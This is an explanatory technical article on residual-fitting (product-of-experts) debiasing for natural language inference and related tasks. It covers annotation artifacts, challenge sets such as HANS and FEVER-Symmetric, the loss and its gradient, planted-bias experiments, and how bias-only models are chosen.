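# Residual-fitting debiasing: training a model on what a bias-only model cannot predict

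## Dataset bias and the tests that expose it

Residual-fitting debiasing trains a classifier to rely less on a known misleading pattern in its training data. First, a bias-only model learns to predict the label from the misleading features alone. Then a main model, which reads the whole input, learns what the bias-only model leaves unexplained. Only the main model, called the debiased model, makes predictions at test time. Researchers developed the method in 2019 on language models that are small by present standards, and they mostly evaluated it on test sets built around a single bias. The main question about the method is whether a gain on such a test set carries over to other biases and other data.

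In this literature, a dataset bias is a link between a feature of the input and the label that holds in the training data but does not hold equally, or at all, where the model will be used. This statistical sense of "bias" is distinct from social prejudice. Most of the features at issue are mundane, such as the presence of the word "not" or the number of words that two sentences share.

### Natural language inference and its two large datasets

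Much of the work uses natural language inference, a task in which the model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and chooses among three labels. *Entailment* means that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is true, *contradiction* means that it must be false, and *neutral* means that it could be either. For example, the premise "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails the hypothesis "Some men are playing a sport".

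That pair comes from SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). About 2,500 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk platform read the caption of a photograph without seeing the photograph, then wrote three new captions for it: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 pairs, split evenly among the labels. Williams, Nangia and Bowman used the same method to build MNLI, the Multi-Genre corpus of 433,000 pairs, described in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017). Its premises come from ten genres, including telephone calls, travel guides and fiction. Only five of the genres appear in the training data, so MNLI has a "matched" test set from those five and a "mismatched"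 one from the rest. *Lost in Inference* (2024) still uses both corpora to evaluate large language models.

The bias arises because each worker knew which label a hypothesis would carry while writing it, and workers in a hurry fall into habits. Two of these habits appear in six randomly chosen MNLI pairs that Williams and colleagues print. Both contradictions have a negation in the hypothesis ("No one noticed and it wasn't funny at all"), and the one entailment repeats part of its premise with a single verb changed. But negation doesn't always mark a contradiction, since one of the neutral hypotheses, about money for emergency housing that was "still not enough", has one too.

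Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) measured these habits in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*. Negation words such as "nobody" and "never" strongly indicate contradiction. Neutral hypotheses tend to be longer and to add a purpose or a cause. Entailed hypotheses replace a specific word with a general one ("animal" for "dog") or drop words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from their premise, compared with 0.2% of the others. Some of these patterns may come from the instructions given to SNLI's workers. The sample answers for "Two dogs are running through a field" included "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" are among the words most typical of entailment.

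An inference label describes the relation between a premise and a hypothesis, so a classifier that reads only the hypothesis should do no better than chance. Gururangan and colleagues trained such a classifier on single words and adjacent word pairs. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set and 53.9% of the matched MNLI set correctly, where always giving the most common label scores 34.3% and 35.4%. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports similar results for six of ten inference datasets. The skew is in the datasets as a whole and doesn't imply that individual labels are wrong. When four more workers relabelled a tenth of SNLI, at least three of the five judgments agreed on 98% of the pairs.

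### A formal definition

He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, put this into probabilities. They split an input x into bias features b, such as the choice of particular words, and other features g, roughly the meaning of the two sentences, whose relation to the label y is stable. They assume that b and g are independent of each other once the label is given. The joint probability of input and label then factors into three terms:

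p(x, y) = p(g | y) · p(y | b) · p(b)

Let p stand for the training data and q for the data on which the model will be used. The first and last terms are the same in both, so p(g | y) = q(g | y) and p(b) = q(b). The middle term differs, and this difference, p(y | b) ≠ q(y | b), is the dataset bias. For example, the word "not" is equally common in both, but the strength of its association with contradiction differs.

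He and colleagues give the example of a model that labels "I love dogs" and "I don't love cats" a contradiction. Invented numbers can show how a well-trained model makes this mistake. Suppose that the meaning of the pair is four times as probable under neutral as under contradiction, but that in the training data a hypothesis with a negation is eight times as likely to be a contradiction as to be neutral. By the factorisation, the two ratios multiply, so the model rates contradiction twice as probable as neutral. In data where negation carries no information about the label, neutral is four times as probable as contradiction. The model has made no error about its training data, so more data of the same kind, or a closer fit to it, would not correct the mistake.

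Which features count as b under this definition depends on q, and nobody has examples from q at training time, so a person has to guess which features will stop predicting the label. The definition also makes a strong independence assumption. Even among contradictions, a pair that a worker made by negating the premise differs in meaning, as well as in wording, from one made by writing that the dogs are sitting on a couch.

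Deleting the words that give away the label also deletes meaning. Without "don't", "I don't love dogs" no longer contradicts "I love dogs" but entails it. According to He and colleagues, the problem is the relation between the features and the label, not the features themselves. Deleting whole examples is not much better. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if one drops every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, which gives the dataset a new bias in the opposite direction. One also loses examples that teach something true, such as that a dog is an animal.

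### Four challenge sets

Held-out data from the same source has the same biases as the training data, so in-distribution accuracy cannot show whether a model relies on them. Researchers therefore build challenge sets, in which a particular bias feature no longer predicts the label or predicts the wrong one. Studies of residual fitting repeatedly use four of these sets.

**HANS** tests whether a model relies on words shared by the premise and hypothesis. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, started from a rule of thumb that a model could easily learn from MNLI: a premise entails any hypothesis made up of its own words. They found 2,158 training pairs that fit the rule and 261 that break it. In 133 of those 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks ("I don't care", "I care"), and a model could handle these with a second rule about negation. So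 MNLI contains very little that would discourage the first rule.

Every hypothesis in HANS uses only words from its premise. Some pairs only share words, as in "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". In others, the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise ("The senator near the lawyer danced", "The lawyer danced") or a complete grammatical unit of it ("If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist", "The actor slept"). For each of these three types, McCoy and colleagues wrote ten sentence templates, five where inferring entailment from the overlap is right and five where it is wrong. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that make sense in either order, so that plausibility would not reveal the label. They also merged neutral and contradiction into one label, non-entailment, because the distinction was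 often unclear in these sentences.

A model that always answers "entailment" scores 50% on HANS overall but zero on the half where the rule fails, so separate scores for the two halves are more informative than the total. The four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI, including Google's BERT, mostly scored below 10% on the half where the rule fails. Templates give control over the examples but limit their variety, so HANS tests only thirty sentence patterns.

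**The hard subsets of SNLI and MNLI** consist of existing examples. Gururangan and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only classifier over the test sets and labelled "hard" every pair that it got wrong, about a third of SNLI's. The neutral pair about emergency housing would probably fall in a hard subset, since "not" suggests contradiction. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, later made hard subsets from MNLI's development data, so researchers can use them without submitting to the competition site that holds the test labels. The sentences in hard subsets are natural, which is a clear advantage over templates. But the classifier that defines a hard subset scores zero on it, so the cues it uses tend to point to the wrong label there, and a model that had learned to answer *against* those cues would score well.

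**FEVER-Symmetric** avoids that problem by balancing its data. FEVER is a fact-verification dataset in which a model reads a claim and evidence from Wikipedia, then decides whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that a BERT model given only the claim reached 61.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The cause again appears to be how annotators wrote the examples. They made false claims by altering true ones, often with a negation, and 83% of occurrences of "did not" in the training claims carry the label "refutes".

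To break the link, the researchers took an existing claim and its evidence and wrote a second pair by hand, with the same label but a contrary fact. They then crossed the two pairs:

| | Evidence: Roth is an English actor and director | Evidence: Roth is an American actor and director |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim: Tim Roth is an English actor** | supports (original pair) | refutes |
| **Claim: Tim Roth is an American actor** | refutes | supports (pair written by hand) |

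Each claim now occurs once with each label, and so does each piece of evidence. Any phrase in a claim, including "did not", therefore appears with the label "refutes" exactly half the time. Knowing who Tim Roth is does not help either, because the model has to judge the claim by the evidence it is given, even when that evidence is false. The set has only 956 pairs, built from 239 originals, and it leaves out the third label. It also has two versions, and *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) uses both, so scores are hard to compare unless the version is stated.

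**VQA-CP** is a dataset for visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image. Many questions have a typical answer, and models learn to give it without much regard to the image. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) pooled the training and validation data of an existing dataset and grouped the questions by their opening words and their answer. For example, "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" are in the same group if both answers are "white". They then assigned each whole group to either a new training set or a new test set, and tried to ensure that the training set still contained the words and answers needed for the test. In the first version of the dataset, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "skiing" in the test set.

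Always giving the most common training answer for each question type scores 35.1% on the original data and 8.4% after the regrouping. The second score would be zero if the human annotators had always agreed. VQA-CP thus has the same weakness as the hard subsets, in a stronger form, because the usual training answer is nearly always wrong and a model can raise its score by avoiding it. Unlike the other three sets, VQA-CP changes the training data as well as the test data.

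### Scores, softmax and cross-entropy

Residual fitting works on a classifier's logits, the scores it gives each possible label before choosing one. Logits can be positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 for entailment, neutral and contradiction become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

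The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. With the scores above, it is about 0.41 if the correct label is entailment and 2.41 if it is contradiction. Standard training adjusts the model to minimize the average cross-entropy over the training data. Using a feature that points to the right label in most training examples lowers this average, whatever the reason for the link, and standard training has no term penalizing its use.

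Residual-fitting debiasing relies on the fact that adding two models' scores before applying softmax is equivalent to multiplying their probabilities and rescaling the products to sum to one. This is true because softmax exponentiates the scores.

### Where the method came from

Three groups published closely related versions of the method in August and September 2019. He et al. came first. They described the main model as fitting the residual of the bias-only model, meaning whatever that model fails to predict, and tested the idea on SNLI and MNLI. *Don't Take the Easy Way Out* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2019) presented the method as training one member of an ensemble, tried several ways of combining the two models, and extended the tests to questions about images and text passages. Karimi Mahabadi et al. added fact verification and trained both models at the same time instead of one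 after the other. Each paper cites at least one of the others as concurrent work.

Clark and colleagues and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues both trace the combination rule to the product of experts, which Hinton (2002) set out in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence*. Hinton multiplied the probability distributions of several simple models, called experts, and rescaled the result, so that each expert could enforce a single constraint. In a model of sentences, for example, one expert might enforce agreement of tenses and another agreement in number between subject and verb. Hinton kept all the experts in the final model, whereas the 2019 groups used the product only during training, with one expert to capture the bias, and then discarded that expert.

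## How a model is fitted to the residual of a bias-only model

In the form that He and colleagues and Clark and colleagues published in 2019, the method has five steps:

1. Train the bias-only model to predict the label from the bias features, using ordinary cross-entropy. For natural language inference, it might read only the hypothesis.
2. Freeze the bias-only model, so that its parameters no longer change.
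3. For each training example, compute both models' scores and add them, label by label.
4. Apply softmax to the sums, compute the cross-entropy for the correct label, and adjust the main model's parameters to reduce it.
5. After training, discard the bias-only model and predict from the main model's scores alone.

Freezing the bias-only model makes it, rather than the main model, account for the bias. If the loss on the summed scores adjusted both models, the main model, which sees the whole input, could learn the bias features itself and leave the bias-only model with little to account for. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues instead train the two models together, but give the bias-only model its own loss, computed from its own predictions. The loss on the combination adjusts only the main model. If the two models share the network that encodes the sentences, the bias-only loss does not update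 that network.

The models only have to score each possible answer, so the method also works outside three-way inference. For questions whose answer is a stretch of a text passage, Clark and colleagues treated the first and last words of the answer as two separate choices and built a bias-only model for each.

The word "residual" comes from regression, where one fits a first model to some numbers, subtracts its predictions, and fits a second model to the remainder. Labels such as "neutral" can't be subtracted, so classifiers add scores instead. Boosting, an older family of methods that trains many weak classifiers in sequence and combines them into a strong one, follows the same logic. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2000), in *Additive logistic regression*, explained its success by showing that it amounts to fitting a sum of models by maximum likelihood, which for a classifier means minimizing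 cross-entropy. Unlike residual-fitting debiasing, boosting keeps every member of the sum for prediction.

### Adding scores multiplies probabilities

Let s_k be the bias-only model's score for label k and m_k the main model's score. Softmax applied to each set of scores alone gives the probabilities B_k and M_k. Softmax applied to the sums gives the combined probability C_k. Since e^(s_k + m_k) = e^(s_k) · e^(m_k), and since the totals by which softmax divides are the same for every label and cancel,

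C_k = B_k · M_k / (B_1 · M_1 + B_2 · M_2 + … + B_K · M_K)

where K is the number of labels. This is a product of experts with two members. Clark and colleagues call it the "bias product" and write it as a sum of log-probabilities instead of raw scores, which makes no difference: a log-probability is a score minus a constant shared by all labels, and softmax ignores such constants.

If the bias-only model assigns a label a probability of exactly zero, multiplying it by the main model's probability still gives zero, and the loss is infinite whenever that label is correct. Clark and colleagues found such zeros in visual question answering, where some answers never occur with some types of question, and removed them by adding a small learned amount to the bias-only probabilities.

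*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) uses the name "product of experts" for a scheme that reweights examples instead of multiplying probabilities. It gives each example a smaller weight the more confident the bias-only model is, whether or not that model's prediction is correct. The scheme therefore downweights examples where the bias-only model is confidently wrong, which residual fitting emphasizes.

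### The loss and its gradient

For an example with correct label y, the loss is the negative logarithm of C_y. Written out, it has three terms:

loss = −log B_y − log M_y + log(B_1 · M_1 + … + B_K · M_K)

The first term is constant because the bias-only model is frozen. The second is the standard training loss. The third is new, and it is largest when both models put most of their probability on the same label. He and colleagues describe it as a regularizer, an extra penalty that pushes the main model's predictions away from those of the bias-only model. On its own, this term would reward any disagreement, including a wrong answer, but the second term still rewards the main model for giving the correct label a high probability.

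Training works by gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to a score is the rate at which the loss rises as that score rises, and each training step moves the score in the opposite direction. To find it, write the loss in terms of scores, as the logarithm of the sum of all e^(s_k + m_k), minus s_y + m_y. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to m_k is C_k, and the last term contributes −1 if k is the correct label. Therefore

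gradient on m_k = C_k − 1 if k is the correct label, and C_k otherwise.

Standard training has the same gradient with M_k in place of C_k. The only difference is that residual fitting compares the label with the combined prediction instead of the main model's own. Early in training, when the main model gives every label about the same score, C_k is roughly equal to B_k, so the push on each score is close to a literal residual, the label (1 for the correct one, 0 for the rest) minus the bias-only model's probability.

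Products of experts were considered hard to train, and Hinton approximated the gradient because his rescaling term summed over every possible image or sentence. A classifier's rescaling term sums only over the labels (three in natural language inference), so the gradient can be computed exactly.

He and colleagues and Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues both point out two extreme cases. If the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 1, then C_y is 1, every gradient is zero, and the main model learns nothing from the example. If the bias-only model spreads its probability evenly over the labels, then C_k equals M_k and the example has the same effect as in standard training. In a third case, the bias-only model is confidently wrong. C_y is then close to zero even if the main model already favours the correct label, so the gradient on that label's score stays close to −1, its largest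 possible magnitude. A mislabelled example that contradicts the bias also gets this large gradient, because the loss treats it the same way as a real counterexample.

For an in-between case with invented numbers, suppose a hypothesis contains "not", so the bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other two labels 0.1 each. Partway through training, the main model gives the labels 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in the same order. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label gives 0.40, 0.03 and 0.02, and dividing these products by their sum, 0.45, gives the combined probabilities.

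| | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-only model | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Main model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Combined | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| **Gradients if contradiction is correct** | | | |
| Standard training | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Residual fitting | −0.11 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| **Gradients if neutral is correct** | | | |
| Standard training | 0.50 | −0.70 | 0.20 |
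| Residual fitting | 0.89 | −0.93 | 0.04 |

If contradiction is correct, the bias-only model already predicts it, and the magnitude of the gradient on the correct label's score shrinks from 0.50 to 0.11. If neutral is correct, as in the MNLI pair about emergency housing that was "still not enough", that magnitude grows from 0.70 to 0.93. The gradient pushing down contradiction's score grows proportionally more, from 0.50 to 0.89, while the one pushing down entailment's score almost disappears. Reweighting can't produce this pattern because a weight multiplies all three gradients of an example by the same factor.

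The loss can also be read as setting a margin. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding Spurious Correlations via Logit Correction*, arrived at nearly the same loss while working on image classifiers that rely on an irrelevant attribute, such as the water or land behind a bird. During training only, they add to each label's score the logarithm of the frequency with which that label and the example's attribute occur together. For any one attribute, this frequency is proportional to the probability of the label given the attribute, so the addition has the same effect as adding the score of a bias-only model that reads the attribute. They then rewrite the loss to show that it requires a different margin for each example. In the table, the bias-only model favours contradiction over neutral by a factor of eight. If neutral is correct, the main model has to score it 2.08 (the natural logarithm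 of 8) higher than contradiction just for the combined scores to tie. If contradiction is correct, the main model can score it 2.08 lower than neutral and still tie.

Because well-predicted examples produce small gradients, He and colleagues' models converged slowly. They therefore trained BERT for eight passes over the data instead of the usual four, and two smaller models for 80 passes instead of 30. Clark and colleagues raise a concern that longer training doesn't address. The main model learns little from examples that the bias-only model already predicts well, which in effect shrinks the training set. Yet those examples may still be useful, since a contradiction that contains "not" is usually also a contradiction in meaning. Clark and colleagues would have preferred a method that stops the main model from relying on the bias but still requires it to solve these examples another way.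 They suspected that this would take finer control over how a model solves individual examples.

### Why the main model should end up with the other features

Gradients describe single training steps. To work out where training leads, Clark and colleagues use Bayes' rule and, like He and colleagues, assume that the bias features b and the other features g are independent given the label y. Bayes' rule, with g held fixed throughout, gives

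p(y | b, g) ∝ p(y | g) · p(b | y, g)

where ∝ means "equal up to a factor that is the same for every label". By the independence assumption, g carries no further information about b once the label is known, so the last factor is simply p(b | y). Applying Bayes' rule again turns this factor into p(y | b) · p(b) / p(y). The term p(b) is the same for every label and drops out:

p(y | b, g) ∝ p(y | g) · p(y | b) / p(y)

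The aim is to model p(y | g), the label's probability given everything except the bias. Training such a model directly is usually impossible because the bias can't be removed from the input. But p(y | b), the label's probability given only the bias, is easy to model, and an ordinary classifier learns p(y | b, g) from the whole input. Residual fitting holds p(y | b) fixed and trains its product with the main model's output to match p(y | b, g), so the main model learns the remaining factor.

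*Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that, for any given bias-only model, the main model with the lowest possible loss has probabilities proportional to p(y | x) / B_y, where x is the whole input. If B_y equals p(y | b), the bias cancels, leaving p(y | g) / p(y). By Bayes' rule this is proportional to p(g | y), so the main model is fitted to exactly the part of the training distribution that He and colleagues' definition takes to be the same in later use.

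The training procedure leaves out the equations' division by p(y), the overall frequency of each label. Clark and colleagues justify this differently for each kind of data. In MNLI the three labels are equally common, so the term is a constant. For questions about text passages, their bias-only models choose among positions in the passage and cannot easily pick up an overall preference for some answers. In visual question answering, they wanted to remove such preferences anyway. On data where one label is much more common than the others, leaving out the division would teach the main model to predict as if all labels were equally common.

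For example, suppose the training data has two equally common labels and two cues that are independent given the label. The bias cue points to the correct label in 90% of examples and the task cue in 80%. Both cues are then right in 72% of examples, only the bias cue in 18%, only the task cue in 8%, and neither in 2%.

| | Cues agree | Cues disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training data | 74% | 26% |
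| How often the bias cue is right | 97% | 69% |
| Bias-only model's probability for the bias cue's label | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Main model's probability for that label after residual fitting | 0.80 | 0.20 |

Even when the cues disagree, the bias cue is right more than half the time, so a model with standard training always chooses the bias cue's label. It scores 90% on held-out data from the same source. If the bias cue becomes random, the model drops to 50%, the same as guessing, although its training data contained plenty of evidence that the task cue works.

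Residual fitting removes the bias by dividing the odds in the training data by the bias-only model's odds. Where the cues disagree, the training data favours the bias cue's label by 18 to 8, or 2.25 to 1, and the bias-only model's odds are 9 to 1. The result is odds of 1 to 4, so the main model gives that label a probability of 0.20 and chooses the task cue's label. Where the cues agree, the odds in the training data are 36 to 1, and dividing by 9 gives 4 to 1. The main model therefore gives the task cue's label a probability of 0.80 in every case and scores 80% whether the bias cue is informative or random.

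The debiased model has lost ten points of accuracy on data like its training data. A better training procedure could not recover them, because a model that ignores the bias cue cannot score above 80% here. He and colleagues expect such a loss because the method assumes that the data will change, so it does not aim for the highest accuracy on data that stay the same. Whether the loss in accuracy is worthwhile depends on how likely the bias cue is to fail. If the cue stayed right more than 80% of the time, the biased model would remain more accurate. Liu and colleagues prove that their version of the loss function leads to the highest group-balanced accuracy, assuming that each example has a single value of the attribute. Group-balanced accuracy is the average accuracy over all combinations of label and attribute, with each combination weighted equally. In the example, it is 80% for residual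 fitting and 50% for standard training.

The main model reads the whole input, so it could still use the bias cue. The loss discourages this because the cue would then count twice. If the task cue is ignored, a model in standard training that starts at 50% for each label lowers its average cross-entropy from 0.69 to 0.33 by giving the bias cue's label 90%. In residual fitting, the frozen bias-only model has already brought the loss down to 0.33. If the main model also gave that label 90%, the combined probability would be 81/82, or nearly 99%, and the loss would rise to 0.45 because the cue is right only 90% of the time.

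All of this assumes unlimited data, a main model flexible enough to reach the best possible fit, and a bias-only model whose probabilities are accurate, not just its choice of label. If the bias-only model gave the cue's label 99% instead of 90%, then when both cues agreed, the division would leave odds of 36 to 99, and the main model would give only 27% to the label both cues support. A main model can also end up biased in the opposite direction when the two kinds of features are not independent given the label.

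### A test with the label leaked into the text

To see how far real networks follow this theory, He and colleagues planted a bias of known strength in SNLI. They began every hypothesis with the name of a label and the word "and", such as "contradiction and". In the training data, the named label was the correct one with a set probability, the leak rate, and was otherwise drawn at random. In the test data, it was always drawn at random. At a leak rate of 90%, the prefix names the correct label in about 93% of the training examples, because a third of the random draws are also correct. A model that always predicts the named label does no better than chance on the test data.

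The bias-only model was a BERT classifier. The researchers showed it the whole hypothesis rather than just the prefix, to imitate the usual situation, in which one suspects that something in the hypothesis reveals the answer but cannot say exactly what. They trained three main models both ways: BERT and two smaller, older networks, Decomposable Attention and ESIM.

With standard training, all three models tolerated a mild leak. Once the leak rate passed 60%, their test accuracy fell sharply, and at 90% it was about 20 points lower than without a leak. BERT lost slightly less accuracy than the other two. The models trained by residual fitting lost at most about 5 points across all leak rates.

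This is good evidence that the mechanism works under favorable conditions. The prefix depends only on the label and on chance, so it is independent of the sentences' meaning given the label, as the theory requires. The bias-only model also has access to the whole prefix. Few natural biases are so easy to separate from the content.

To explain why the debiased models still lose accuracy, He and colleagues consider an ideal bias-only model, which would predict every leaked example perfectly and give all labels equal probability on the others. Given the gradient's two extreme cases, training with this model would be the same as deleting the leaked examples and applying standard training to the rest. They also ran this version, and it did better throughout than standard training on the full data. Its accuracy still fell at high leak rates because so little data remained. At a leak rate of 90%,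 only about 55,000 of SNLI's 549,367 training pairs were left. At least part of the 5-point drop therefore comes from a shortage of useful examples and not from reliance on the prefix. In practice, a bias-only model cannot reach this ideal, because it sees only the prefix and cannot distinguish a deliberate leak from a random draw. At a leak rate of 90%, its best prediction is to give the label named in the prefix a probability of about 93% every time.

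The debiased models also started with slightly lower accuracy than the others, before the leak had any effect. According to He and colleagues, this is because the hypothesis-only model learns useful features along with the bias, so the main model cannot fully learn those features.

Clark and colleagues ran a similar test on MNLI that allows a more exact calculation. They put the token "0", "1" or "2" before each hypothesis, chosen to match the correct label 80% of the time, and gave the bias-only model only that token. The main model was a recurrent network similar to ESIM.

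| | Token random | Token informative, as in training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.4% | 86.5% |
| Residual fitting | 76.3% | 81.3% |
| Training on data with a random token | 78.9% | 78.9% |

The last row shows the same network's accuracy when the token never carries any information. Relative to that baseline, residual fitting recovered about seven tenths of the accuracy lost to the planted token. The other three tenths are partly due to the main model still using the token, even though the bias was specified exactly. A model that ignored the token would score the same in both columns, but the debiased model scored 5 points higher when the token was informative, compared with 17 points higher for standard training.

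Residual fitting fails completely when the leak rate reaches 100%. With standard training, the model can fit every label using the prefix alone, without using the sentences' meaning. With residual fitting, the bias-only model predicts every training example perfectly, so every gradient is zero and the main model's parameters keep their initial values. Both models perform at chance on the test. In this artificial case, one could remove the prefix and train on the half a million correctly labelled sentence pairs, but natural biases are seldom so easy to remove. The method depends on examples in which the bias feature is missing or points to the wrong label. He and colleagues conclude that where there are none, one has to collect new data or alter the existing examples to create some.

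## Choosing the bias features and training the bias-only model

In the two leak tests, the researchers knew the bias because they had planted it. With natural data, someone has to choose the bias-only model's input features. These features must capture the bias precisely, since residual fitting discounts only what the bias-only model can predict. They must also exclude information that the task needs, since the method discounts that too. He et al. concede that a chosen set may miss part of the bias and also capture some of the meaning.

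The method is based on the assumption that a model with too little of the input to solve the task should do badly. If it does well, a dataset bias is probably the reason. A classifier that reads only the hypothesis clearly has too little of the input. This is less clear for a classifier that knows which words occur in both sentences but not their order, because the words alone narrow down what the sentences could mean.

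### Three bias-only models for natural language inference

He and colleagues compared three bias-only models:

- The hypothesis-only model is the BERT classifier from their leak test.
- The bag-of-words model adds up the word vectors of each sentence (a word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning), which discards word order. A small network then reads the two sums, their difference and their product.
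- The handcrafted model reads the words that the hypothesis shares with the premise, the words that only the hypothesis has, the proportion of all distinct words that the two sentences have in common, the presence of "not" or "n't", and the difference in length.

They used each one to debias BERT, Decomposable Attention and ESIM. The table gives accuracy on data from the same source as the training data.

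| | Standard training | Hypothesis only | Bag of words | Handcrafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Bias-only model alone** | | | | |
| SNLI | – | 61.8 | 81.2 | 76.7 |
| MNLI | – | 52.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| **Main model on SNLI** | | | | |
| BERT | 90.8 | 89.8 | 84.7 | 86.5 |
| Decomposable Attention | 85.3 | 83.9 | 62.6 | 75.0 |
| ESIM | 88.0 | 86.3 | 62.3 | 79.2 |
| **Main model on MNLI** | | | | |
| BERT | 84.5 | 84.3 | 82.1 | 81.7 |
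| Decomposable Attention | 72.2 | 68.6 | 56.3 | 58.8 |
| ESIM | 78.1 | 75.0 | 68.8 | 68.9 |

The bag-of-words model is the most accurate of the three bias-only models, which is a warning sign. On SNLI it comes within about four points of Decomposable Attention with standard training, so a good part of what it has learned is probably the task itself. When debiasing discounts all of that, BERT loses 6 points on SNLI and the two smaller models lose 23 and 26. With the hypothesis-only model, none of them loses more than 2 points on SNLI.

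He and colleagues give two reasons for the heavy losses. First, the bag-of-words model captures a rough distribution of possible meanings, so the main model may discard useful information. Second, Decomposable Attention compares words without regard to their order, so it can learn little beyond what a bag-of-words model learns, whereas BERT can learn much more. The second reason cannot fully explain the losses, because ESIM uses word order and lost even more on SNLI.

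He and colleagues also tried a cruder method, which deletes every training example that the bias-only model labels correctly and applies standard training to the rest. Broad features do even more damage under this method. With bag-of-words as the bias-only model, BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell to 35.8%, and ESIM's fell to 22.2%, well below chance. In the remaining examples, the word cues point mostly to wrong labels.

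### A good bias-only model fails on the challenge set

If the features capture the bias that a challenge set targets, a model that relies on them alone should do badly on that set. He and colleagues use this as a check on their choice of features. Their HANS results are F1 scores, which combine precision (how many of the pairs given a label deserve it) with recall (how many of the pairs that deserve it get it). A model that always answers "entailment" has an F1 of 66.7 on entailment and zero on non-entailment. These are the scores for non-entailment on the three types of pair in HANS:

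| | Shared words only | Unbroken stretch | Grammatical unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bias-only model alone** | | | |
| Hypothesis only | 44.4 | 44.3 | 16.7 |
| Bag of words | 16.0 | 33.7 | 38.5 |
| Handcrafted | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **BERT** | | | |
| Standard training | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| Debiased, hypothesis only | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| Debiased, bag of words | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| Debiased, handcrafted | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |
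| **ESIM** | | | |
| Standard training | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Debiased, hypothesis only | 10.5 | 16.3 | 29.3 |
| Debiased, bag of words | 14.4 | 20.1 | 22.7 |
| Debiased, handcrafted | 19.6 | 39.4 | 48.3 |

The handcrafted model fails completely, but it produces the best debiased model in eight of the nine comparisons (three main models on three types of pair). It raised Decomposable Attention's non-entailment scores from below 1 to between 27 and 48. BERT's entailment scores rose from about 67 to between 71 and 77.

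In the ninth comparison, debiasing with the hypothesis-only model raised BERT's score on the first type of pair from 7.8 to 79.8, more than the overlap features did, even though the hypothesis-only model has no information about overlap. Chance may be part of the explanation. Clark and colleagues noticed that BERT's HANS scores vary widely between training runs. Their BERT with standard training correctly labelled an average of 49% of the non-entailed pairs of this type over eight runs, whereas an F1 of 7.8 means that He and colleagues' model found very few of them.

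He and colleagues also found a case where the check reveals a problem. A set of "stress tests" for MNLI attaches irrelevant phrases, such as "false is not true", to lower word overlap and add negation. The handcrafted model has features for both overlap and negation, but it lost little accuracy on these tests, which suggests that the attached phrases disturb models in some other way. Accordingly, debiasing BERT with the handcrafted model did little. BERT's F1 on entailment rose from 2.4 to 4.3 on the negation test and fell from 19.2 to 15.0 on the overlap test.

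### Prior knowledge or leakage from the test

The check has an awkward side, because anyone who runs it has looked at the test. Clark and colleagues chose features that were closer still to the tests. For HANS, their bias-only model was a linear classifier with five features:

1. whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise;
2. whether every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise;
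3. the percentage of the hypothesis's words that appear in the premise;
4. the average distance between the words of one sentence and their nearest counterparts in the other, measured with word vectors;
5. the largest of those distances.

They also forced this model to give neutral and contradiction the same probability. HANS merges the two labels, and overlap is mainly a cue for entailment. Dividing by equal bias-only probabilities leaves the ratio between the two labels unchanged, so the main model learns to tell neutral from contradiction much as it would in standard training. Finally, they weighted the examples so that entailment and non-entailment counted equally, since the bias-only model would otherwise have learned that non-entailment is twice as common.

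The first two features nearly match the definitions of two of the three pair types in HANS, but someone who had never seen HANS could have chosen them because the pattern is visible in MNLI.

A second experiment shows how much tailoring can matter. SQuAD is a dataset of questions whose answers are stretches of a Wikipedia passage, and models trained on it tend to pick an answer from whichever sentence shares the most words with the question. Adversarial SQuAD exploits this by adding to each passage a distractor sentence that resembles the question but answers a different one. Clark and colleagues' general bias-only model scored each sentence by TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight. Their tailored version ignored pronouns and numbers, because they knew that the distractors never repeat a pronoun or number from the question.

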